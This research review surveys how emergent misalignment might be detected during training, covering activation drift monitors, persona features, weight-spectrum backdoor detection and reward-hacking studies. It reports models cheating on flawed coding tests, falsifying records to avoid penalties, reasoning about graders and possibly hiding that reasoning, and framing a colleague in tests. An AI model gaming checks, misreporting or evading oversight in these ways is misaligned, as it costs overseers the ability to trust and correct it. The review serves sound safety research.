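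In the medical runs with bad data, hallucination rose before malice. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* gives the lead as about 18–22 checkpoints (36–44 steps), but the detailed results suggest a shorter one. Hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malice at steps 14–16, a gap of six or seven checkpoints. By step 20, malice had reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. The warning therefore lasted only about 3% of the training run.

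In the mathematics runs, hallucination rose above 60 while malice stayed below 1. Of the four runs with bad data, rising hallucination therefore came before malice in two and was a false alarm in the other two. Hallucination peaked at about 95 in medicine, so an alarm set at, say, 80 would not have gone off in the mathematics runs. But the medical peak came between steps 20 and 60, when malice had already started, so raising the threshold to avoid false alarms could remove most of the advance warning.

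Training on wrong answers teaches a model to give wrong answers, so the rise in hallucination may mostly show that the model is learning its task. Insecure code raises the same problem. Schreiber and Goldstein's models had mostly learned to write it before misalignment appeared, but models that stayed aligned presumably learned to write it too. Developers can't identify dangerous runs from a sign that appears whenever training works.

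Telling a half-trained model to be evil is a more specific test. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, this exposed an early change in Qwen3-235B but a much smaller one in DeepSeek-V3.1. Developers may also do better by scoring each kind of misbehaviour separately. Across eight open models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that deception rose most consistently, while other changes varied considerably. Deception is therefore worth tracking, but the study tested finished models, so its results don't show whether deception rises first.

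### Persona features in models that still pass

A feature inside the network can change even when the model's answers look fine. Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each, with a different share of bad examples in each set. Misalignment appeared on their standard questions when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. But the toxic persona feature, which they had found by comparing models before and after training on bad examples, was substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

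OpenAI hopes to develop such methods into an "early warning system" for use during training. The result is encouraging because it shows that a developer checking a slightly contaminated model could learn something that the standard questions miss. But the measurements came from separate finished models trained on different amounts of bad data, so they don't show that the feature rises before behaviour changes within a single training run.

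The zero scores may also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code looked aligned on standard questions but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the training data. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat, whereas Wang and colleagues mixed it with secure code, so the two sets of models may differ. Still, the persona feature may have been detecting existing misalignment that the questions missed, rather than a change that came before misalignment.

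### A direct test of lead time

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured whether an internal alarm comes before the behaviour in the same run. They used four open chat models with 7–9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction in each model for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and averaged the activations. For each trait, they calculated

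drift = (average activation now − average activation before training) · trait direction

The monitor is a statistical model, fitted on four datasets, that estimates the current rate of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. It was tested on three other datasets, where a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous.

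The monitor gave much less advance notice than its accuracy might suggest. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero. The longest average lead for any combination of model and dataset was ten steps, for Llama 3.1 8B trained on risky financial advice.

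This is good evidence that activations reveal a change as it happens, but weaker evidence that no earlier sign exists. Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to the current rate of misalignment, so we would expect a well-fitted monitor to change along with behaviour. A monitor fitted to the rate 20 steps later might detect an earlier sign. The timing is also coarse, because checkpoints were ten steps apart and each was tested on only 72 questions, so about five bad answers were enough to cross the threshold.

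An alarm at 6% can still be useful if behaviour keeps getting worse. One dataset of subtly wrong professional advice eventually took the Llama model to 29%. A developer who stopped training at the alarm would have avoided most of that, even though misbehaviour had already begun.

### Telling a dangerous change from a harmless one

Nghiem and colleagues also built a monitor from a single "evil" persona vector, but it did worse. It missed only 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but raised an alarm on 25.5% of safe ones.

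Nearly half the checkpoints in the test were dangerous, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. Suppose only 50 of a developer's next 1,000 checkpoints are dangerous and the error rates stay the same. The evil vector would catch 48 of them and raise 242 false alarms, so five out of six alarms would be false. The seven-trait monitor would catch 49 and raise 19 false alarms.

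Harmless training also changes a model's activations. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama and Qwen models, training on the harmless answers caused 72% and 65% as much drift as training on the dangerous ones, but almost none of the models' answers were misaligned afterwards. The full monitor still separated the two cases well, with false alarms on 0.9% of safe checkpoints. The pattern of drift across several traits was more informative than the total amount.

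The monitor missed more dangerous checkpoints when it used directions other than the seven traits. The miss rate was 36.9% with seven unrelated traits, such as formality and humour, and 43.9% with random directions. This supports the legibility claim, because directions that people had named in advance detected misalignment better than directions without a relevant meaning.

But the monitor also needs examples of dangerous training. When its calibration data included no harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints produced by such advice. When the researchers also removed the extreme-sports data, leaving two of the four models with no dangerous examples, it missed 68.0%. A monitor calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

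Full fine-tuning left even less time for a warning. The drift that took about 60 steps to build up with LoRA was already complete at the first measurement, ten steps in. The internal change was itself abrupt, at least at the resolution of the measurements. The monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints in the full fine-tuning runs.

The training method can also change which way a model's activations move. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt report that LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned and moved its activations towards a misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning on the same code did not cause broad misalignment and moved the activations away from that direction, so the movement matched the model's behaviour in both cases. But when they used a second, independently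 built direction, full fine-tuning also moved the activations towards misalignment, though less than LoRA did. Comparisons between runs may therefore be more reliable than a fixed alarm threshold.

### Forecasts from the first training step

A gradient shows which way training is about to push a model, so it could provide a warning before training begins. This is the idea behind Nadaf's first-step forecasts. Nadaf prepared a misaligned answer and an aligned one for each test question and calculated

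margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

Nadaf then worked out the first update that training on a dataset would make. With Adam, a standard training algorithm, this update changes nearly every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. If u is the direction of the update, the forecast for a question is

forecast = (gradient of the margin) · u

A positive forecast means that the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

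These forecasts predict later movement well mainly because some questions are easier to move than others. They also rate friendly chat as slightly more dangerous than insecure code, so a warning threshold low enough to flag the insecure code would also flag the chat.

The average margin rose early in training on insecure code, by 37 nats after 20 steps and by 40 after 375. A judge still found few misaligned answers at the end of training, so this large change in log-probabilities barely showed in behaviour. One reason is that the average margin started at about −79, and a rise of 40 still left the aligned answer more likely in most cases. However, the rise would be a poor warning sign, because training on the educational version also raised the margin by 35.

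In related work, Zhang and colleagues report that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. Both methods could make behavioural tests more sensitive by helping developers choose questions that are likely to show a change. Deciding whether to use a dataset is a different problem, since a developer has to know whether it will do more harm than the alternatives.

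*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether alignment failures can be predicted before fine-tuning. Its benchmark combines 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes from earlier alignment research. For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that training will significantly increase that failure. The forecasts are well above chance, although the forecaster never has access to the model. Such a forecast gives the earliest possible warning, but only of failures that someone has already listed.

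### Reading the weights

The size of the change in the weights is a poor warning sign. In Nghiem and colleagues' tests, a monitor based on the overall size of the LoRA update missed half of the dangerous checkpoints, and one based on training loss missed 47%. Rao and colleagues found no reliable signal in the size of the gradients or in turns in the path of the weights. Gradients were smaller on safe financial advice than on risky advice, but the safe answers were also longer, so the difference may have little to do with safety.

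The direction of the change is more informative. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and break the difference down by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to activations along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u, with strength σ. The terms with the largest σ show what fine-tuning changed most, without the need to name a concept or collect examples of it. Zhong and Raghunathan then watch for inputs that produce unusual activations along the output directions of those terms.

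In tests on models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model abandon its safety rules, the method flagged 93–100% of the triggered cases, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. Applied to commercial chat models, it revealed training on emoji use and on writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Neither is dangerous, but few auditors would have thought to look for them. Some of these findings were checked against the published training data of one model, OLMo.

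However, Zhong and Raghunathan studied finished models, so their results don't show how early a warning would come during training. The monitor detects a backdoor when someone uses it, which may be soon enough to block the response but is not a sign that training is about to create a backdoor. A large change in the weights also isn't necessarily harmful.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) argues for inspecting LoRA weights directly, which doesn't require running the model. Behavioural tests are slow and expensive, and people can game them. The study examines whether the geometry of the weights can identify the training objective and predict later harm.

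A monitor shouldn't just look for a persona's activation direction in the weights, because hardly any of the weight change in Nadaf's experiments lay along it. Comparing the weight changes of three misaligned models did reveal directions where fine-tuning concentrated its changes, by about a hundredfold. Those directions would be a better reference, provided that harmless training changes the weights little along them. But a developer needs known misaligned models to find them, so this approach loses the main advantage of reading weights without choosing a concept.

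### Misalignment that depends on context

All these measurements of lead time assume that researchers know when misbehaviour starts, but they may not. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on good data after the bad data can stop misalignment from appearing in standard tests but leave it in contexts that resemble the original training. In some models, it remained in those contexts after 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Diluting the bad data or using inoculation prompts can have the same effect. With inoculation prompts, training on the model's own answers or including its reasoning generally reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

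A score of zero therefore means only that the model behaved well in the contexts tested. If the questions detect misbehaviour late, an internal signal can look like an early warning when it is merely a more sensitive test. An internal monitor can also miss misbehaviour. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated theirs on scores from standard questions and read activations on neutral prompts, so it might not register a persona that becomes active only in particular contexts. They say they did not test deliberately hidden backdoors.

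More varied tests would help, but nobody can test every context. An auditor who has the training data can at least design questions that resemble it. Outside auditors often don't have it, so weight-based methods are most attractive when a company has released a model but not its training data.

### Concepts nobody thought to watch

When researchers already know which concepts to watch, legibility gives them part of the warning they otherwise lack. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor detected misalignment accurately and used fewer resources than repeated behavioural tests, but in most runs it detected the change just after it happened. The persona feature in GPT-4o responded to amounts of bad data that the standard questions missed, but no one has shown that it rises before behaviour changes within a single run. The claim that nothing measurable precedes an abrupt change is therefore too strong,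 though there is still little evidence of a dependable precursor.

A monitor's list of concepts can seem sensible and still omit the one that matters most. Power-seeking is one of the most feared traits in an AI system, yet it contributed the least on average to Nghiem and colleagues' monitor. A version using only honesty worked nearly as well as one using all seven traits, missing 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. Another version, using harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, had looked robust during calibration but missed every dangerous checkpoint in the Llama model. The researchers found this only because they already had misaligned models to test on.

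Some relevant concepts are harder to predict. Several of the features that control misalignment in GPT-4o concern sarcasm, but few people would have monitored sarcasm to find out whether bad car advice was making a model malicious. The relevant concept is even harder to predict for the model trained on outdated bird names. A monitor for the 19th century would probably have been easy to build, since old-fashioned writing is easy to recognise, but nobody had a reason to build one before seeing the model's answers.

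One solution is to track every feature and have people interpret those that rise. Wang and colleagues partly did this by ranking features on the training data alone, but they don't know how well researchers could pick out the features that matter without already knowing the misbehaviour. Their case was also relatively easy, as they acknowledge, because the fine-tuning was short and a judge could readily spot the bad behaviour.

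A varied list of features might still catch some failures that nobody had listed, as the toxic persona feature did with the model trained to cheat on coding tests. It is less likely to help with a concept as far from ordinary misconduct as the 19th century.

Researchers could measure how much warning an open-ended search provides by recording all the features throughout many training runs and giving the records to auditors who haven't seen the models' later answers. The auditors would name the rising concepts and predict what each model will do. Some of the runs should be harmless, because otherwise an auditor who always predicts trouble would look successful.

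## Goals that training builds without reusing a character

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that took on a character, such as a reckless adviser. To tell whether the character makes a change readable or broad, researchers need to compare these models with ones that gained a lasting tendency from training some other way. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check is a good place to look, because the reward depends only on whether the model's own answers pass. The answers in a fine-tuning dataset, by contrast, may imply a particular kind of author.

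### Cheating without a villain

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on coding tasks with flawed automatic checks. A model could earn the reward by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Earlier experiments usually had one to three exploits that worked every time, so a model could memorise them. These tasks needed a wider range of strategies, and most exploits worked on only some of the tasks. The researchers never told the models that exploits existed.

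Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first, while Kimi never said it was going to cheat. The cheating carried over to tasks outside the training set, including a chess environment where a model can beat a strong program by cheating. In another new environment, exploits became steadily more common as training went on.

The exploiting spread unevenly to new environments, though. Yudelson and Ivanov expected the trained models to exploit some of these environments every time, but the models didn't. They often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. In a maze task, a model could have looked for the file that calculated its reward. It rarely did, but when it looked, it exploited what it found.

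Almost nothing changed where there was no obvious reward to gain. Misaligned answers to the questions from Betley and colleagues stayed at around 1%. An automated auditor found no significant difference between GPT-OSS-120B before and after training. Scores were near zero on six tests from earlier work at Anthropic, which give a model chances to misbehave, such as by sabotaging research or helping malicious users. Kimi sometimes failed a test about disrupting a monitoring system, but it had done so before training too.

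Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to produce broad misalignment by reversing inoculation prompting. Partway through training, they added an instruction that the model must never cheat because cheating would be "terrible and evil". If training changes a model through what its answers imply about its character, cheating after this warning should imply a very bad character and so produce broad misalignment. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but scores on the misalignment tests barely changed. The models never mentioned the warning in the transcripts. This result fits poorly with the inference account, although the models had already learned to cheat when the warning was added and may have learned to ignore that part of the prompt.

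Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of strategies and a slight tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward or a bad character. Their main evidence is that the models did well in situations like the training tasks but poorly elsewhere. A general drive should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever a model could game the reward.

If they are right, the models acquired something closer to a collection of habits than to a goal. The behaviour spread much less than emergent misalignment does, but it was harder to summarise. Although the researchers had designed the training tasks and knew that the models cheated, they predicted poorly where the cheating would appear.

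### Why the misalignment stayed narrow

Yudelson and Ivanov consider several other explanations. One is that these two models resist broad misalignment, but supervised fine-tuning on bad examples made both of them broadly misaligned, so any resistance would have to be specific to reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning may also have been too short or badly tuned, which they can't rule out, especially for Kimi. Another possible explanation is that nearly all the tasks involved software, though earlier researchers had produced broad misalignment from coding tasks alone.

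Another possibility is that variety prevented it. A model with only one or two exploits to learn might adopt the character of a cheat, while a model that needs many might learn each one separately. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that this explanation is somewhat after the fact. They also suggest that this may only happen if the model connects its behaviour with the concept of "reward hacking", which is linked to scheming and malice. Earlier experiments described the exploits to the model, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, which are invented articles and posts used as training text. Without such descriptions, the model might learn to cheat without connecting cheating to scheming or malice.

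The UK AI Security Institute had already run a version with descriptions. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce a result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on Anthropic's own training tasks. The Institute used two open models from the Olmo 3 family, two from GPT-OSS, and only three exploits.

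Most of the models learned to cheat, but their misalignment was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, a small Olmo model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from Betley and colleagues. That run averaged 12.8% across tests, and most runs scored much lower. Fine-tuning the larger Olmo model on insecure code raised its average by only about 4 points, so for Olmo models, reinforcement learning didn't clearly cause less misalignment than fine-tuning on bad examples.

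Golechha and colleagues guessed that more varied exploits would produce more misalignment, because a model that can't memorise them would need a general reward-seeking mechanism. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tasks and found near-zero misalignment scores, which counts against that guess.

The effect was much clearer in a third study. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B hints about exploits and trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Over a run of only 24 steps, misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but only in runs where it learned to cheat. An inoculation prompt that described cheating as acceptable kept misalignment at about the level of models that never cheated.

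Jose and Stastny also tried to break the link between cheating and malice before the model learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model's answers then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat it became more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents. In a control experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions. This is good evidence that the other traits a model picks up when it learns to cheat depend on what it associates with cheating, and that an existing association is hard to override.

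| Study | Models | What the models learned about exploits beforehand | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Nothing | Near zero |
| Golechha and colleagues | Two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models | Descriptions in prompts, synthetic documents or both | Inconsistent, mostly on one or two tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hints in prompts, in some runs after synthetic documents | Clear rise as cheating began |

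The table fits the idea that a model needs the concept of reward hacking before cheating can change its character. But the studies used different models, and the results for the one model used in two of them are evidence against this idea. In the Institute's experiments, GPT-OSS-120B hardly became more misaligned even when prompts described the exploits, and its misalignment score fell when both prompts and documents were used. The comparison is imperfect because the model didn't learn to cheat in every run, but something about it seems to limit how far misalignment spreads from cheating under reinforcement learning.

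A model's earlier safety training may affect how misaligned it becomes in later training. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, models without safety training became much more misaligned than models with it. They saw no such difference with supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because it generates its own training data.

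A model trained with reinforcement learning can still take on a character. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a score alone was enough to elicit one. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes work in which Jørgenvåg and colleagues trained open models with an AI grader and got stronger misalignment than from supervised fine-tuning on the same number of samples.

However, the published results may overstate how often this happens. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to cause broad misalignment by teaching reward hacking. Even getting a model to cheat can be difficult. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that no affordable training run produced high rates of reward hacking.

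Another commenter asked whether Yudelson and Ivanov had tested their models with prompts like those used in training. This is probably the most important gap in the study because, as with the models Dubiński and colleagues tested, near-zero scores on standard questions don't rule out a bad character that appears only in coding sessions.

### Is reward-seeking a pretrained concept?

A later experiment challenges the toolkit interpretation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores a model's answers, will reward. To measure it, they changed those beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and another party, such as users, prefers an equivalent way. They trained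 a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then

grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. Using two parties matters because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may assume that users share it.

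Redwood Research supplied two reward-hacking models, one based on GPT-OSS-120B and one on Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues don't say whether these are the models Yudelson and Ivanov trained. The gap, averaged over the parties opposed to the grader, rose from 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS-120B to 86 in the reward hacker, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

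The two interpretations may be compatible. Højmark and colleagues gave the models a belief about what the grader wanted, which they only had to act on. In the maze, a model had to find that out for itself. GPT-OSS-120B may therefore have acquired a real preference for reward without the persistence to look for it. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that limited ability explains some of the unevenness. Kimi's small change fits the toolkit interpretation better.

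Larger training runs show a similar tendency. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines the company's reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. It increased over the run, even in tests where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. One narrow form, mentions of possibly being in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on such tests, although the run included no alignment training.

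A model can misbehave frequently without adopting a villainous persona. In these tests, the model often took misaligned actions. In one test, it falsified records to avoid a penalty in 95% of samples late in the run. But OpenAI found no case in which it adopted a misaligned persona like the "bad boy" that Wang and colleagues saw, and no misaligned answers to the questions from Betley and colleagues. Successful reward hacking also remained rare during this part of training.

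Højmark and colleagues measured what this model's behaviour depended on. They gave early and late checkpoints from the same run a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
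| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On coding style, the model became increasingly sensitive to the grader over four checkpoints. The trend was clearest in two kinds of test and weak or uncertain in two others. The model's sensitivity to other parties changed comparatively little. Four checkpoints are too few to rule out a jump between two of them, but nothing here looks like the sharp change in DeepSeek-V3.1.

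It is harder to tell whether this tendency reuses a pretrained concept. Human text describes many people who work for an examiner's approval, so a base model surely represents something like it. Højmark and colleagues call the grader, the user and the developer "natural abstractions" that any capable model has reason to represent. Their experiment is evidence that the concept is at least connected to ordinary language. Reading invented articles about a grader's taste in Python changed the code the model wrote, which shouldn't happen if the model were pursuing some internal quantity with no human counterpart.

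That doesn't show where the concept came from, because reinforcement learning also gives a model strong incentives to learn about its grader. Højmark and colleagues mention interpretability work on Claude Fable 5 that found internal representations distinguishing easily exploited tasks from others. The distinction grew over training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The steering result establishes that the representation has a causal role, but someone would have to find the same direction in the base model to show that it originated in pretraining.

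Reward-seeking probably reuses a concept from pretraining but not a persona, because being graded is a situation that very different people respond to. An auditor can therefore name the motive accurately and still find it hard to predict behavior from it. The late o3 checkpoint kept either 91% or 13% of its promises depending on its belief about the grader, so the auditor would need to know that belief as well as the motive.

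The model's written reasoning is an unreliable source for either. Over the run, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight, which OpenAI's researchers noticed only after extensive manual reading. They also couldn't tell from the reasoning why the model took misaligned actions. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, o3's thoughts about what testers want it to think have so many layers that they allow almost any interpretation.

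Later training made this even harder to judge. In the released version of o3, metagaming in the record-falsifying test had fallen from 55% to 3% of samples, and falsification from 95% to under 1%. The model may have acquired better motives, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders, and OpenAI could not yet tell which. Training can produce the second outcome. When Golechha and colleagues penalised a model for moving far from its original predictions, it still learned to cheat, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem.

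### Could something other than the Assistant have goals?

Reward-seeking might belong to the Assistant or to the network that produces the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much agency the network itself has.

On the operating system view, the network is like a neutral simulation and has no aims of its own. Only the characters inside it pursue goals. Post-training may add simple machinery, such as a filter that blocks certain content, but no new agent. The shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster that AI researchers draw wearing a friendly mask, is the opposite extreme. On this view, the network has its own aims, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those aims.

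The router view lies between these. Suppose post-training rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. No character would have engagement as a goal, but the system as a whole would pursue it, so an auditor who examined each character would miss it. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple, though, and its goal to be predictable from what training rewarded, so someone who knew the reward could guess the goal without interpretability tools.

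Some evidence counts against the strongest shoggoth view, in which the network has lasting aims of its own. Such aims might be expected to appear outside conversations, but Marks and colleagues say that they typically see no more sign of this in post-trained models than in base models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file.

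They also report an exception. In one message, a user offers one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The pattern held on average over 50 versions, which combined five liked and five disliked tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

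A pure predictor of text should give heads and tails equal probability for a fair coin, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues point out that several views can explain this. The network may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. The Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, which would fit the operating system view. Or the network may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

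Another possible explanation is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to steer text away from dangerous material, which would make "tails" unlikely even without any preference between tasks. Outside chats, it always changed the subject when given the opening of instructions for making a biological weapon. Repeating the experiment with disliked but harmless tasks would test this explanation.

Another variation could separate leakage from preferences that belong to the network by repeating the coin test while the model plays an evil character. Gilg and colleagues found that a model's preferences between tasks changed when it played such a character. If the coin started to favour harmful tasks, the preferences would seem to belong to the active character. If it kept favouring the Assistant's usual choices, something more lasting than the current character would be responsible. As it stands, the experiment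 rules out the idea that a post-trained model is only a predictor, but it is weak evidence for a hidden agent.

### Will longer post-training mean less reuse?

Networks can learn to pursue goals without copying anyone. Marks and colleagues cite systems that started from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing a human game. Language models differ because they begin reinforcement learning with a huge number of characters and skills learned in pretraining, and much of post-training may only bring these out.

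The evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and others (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar ciphers that are rare in pretraining data. That suggests post-training adds little new. They also cite Donoway and others (2025), who fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Both results concern abilities in models from 2025, and a model could use a new skill for an old motive, so neither is much evidence about where goals come from.

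The length of training might matter. Suppose an assistant can earn 90% of the available reward on a set of coding tasks by behaving like a conscientious engineer. Early in training, it improves fastest by becoming more like that engineer. After that, the last 10% can come only from things the engineer doesn't know or wouldn't do, such as guessing how a particular grader works. A short run would therefore mostly select a character, while more of a long run would go toward training whatever that character lacks. The growth of metagaming during o3's training is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. Højmark and colleagues also warn that more reinforcement learning could reshape a model's concepts until ordinary text no longer describes them well.

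However, a pattern that one generation of AI systems learned through reinforcement can become a familiar character for the next, because text about earlier systems enters the pretraining data of later ones. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that this could explain their result. The internet now contains many descriptions of coding agents that game their tests without being evil, and a model that learns to cheat may adopt that character instead of a villain's. The commenter thought this unlikely for GPT-OSS but possible for Kimi. If it's true, Kimi's toolkit belongs to a character after all, and the comparison case is less different than it looks. Behaviour alone can't settle this, so researchers would have to look for a representation of such agents in Kimi before it learns to cheat, then block that representation during the training.

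### A consistent character may be easier to read and riskier to change

Another commenter on the same post proposed that models differ in how consistent their characters are across contexts. A consistent character should be less likely to behave unexpectedly in a strange situation but more vulnerable to emergent misalignment, because a change in one context would carry over to the others. The commenter suspected that Claude models are more consistent than the models Yudelson and Ivanov used.

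If a single character governs an assistant's behavior in ten domains, the assistant's honesty in one domain is correlated with its honesty in the others. An auditor who studies two domains can therefore make a good guess about the other eight, but for the same reason, bad training in one domain may corrupt all ten. If the assistant has a separate habit for each domain, bad training may corrupt only one, but the auditor has to test every domain to find it.

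Some evidence fits this, since MacDiarmid and colleagues found strong, broad misalignment in Anthropic's models, while the Institute found less in open ones. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may have a weaker sense of self, since many struggle even to name themselves, and so may not generalise from doing bad things to being a bad model. But Anthropic's models also differ from the open ones in size, training tasks and much else, and one open model, Llama-3.3-70B, became clearly misaligned. Another commenter suspected that models without prior reasoning training are more susceptible, which would fit the Llama and GPT-OSS results without appealing to consistency.

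In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the training domains, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. This supports the idea that rewarding a trait can change behaviour widely, but it doesn't show that more consistent models change more.

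Other results don't fit this idea so easily. The safety-trained models in Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments became less misaligned, even though one might expect safety training to make a character more consistent. Safety training may make a character harder to change, in which case consistency would have two opposite effects. Some of Weckauff and colleagues' models gave harmful answers on many subjects while describing themselves as aligned, so a model's behavior can evidently be consistent across subjects without matching its description of itself.

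Nobody has yet measured a model's consistency and then tested how far the effects of bad training spread. Golechha and colleagues propose part of this experiment, training a stronger character into an open model before it learns to cheat. Researchers could give several versions of one model different amounts of character training, measure how well each version's behaviour in a few domains predicts its behaviour in the rest, and then train them all on the same flawed tasks. If the trade-off is real, the versions that were easiest to predict beforehand should misbehave in the most domains afterwards.
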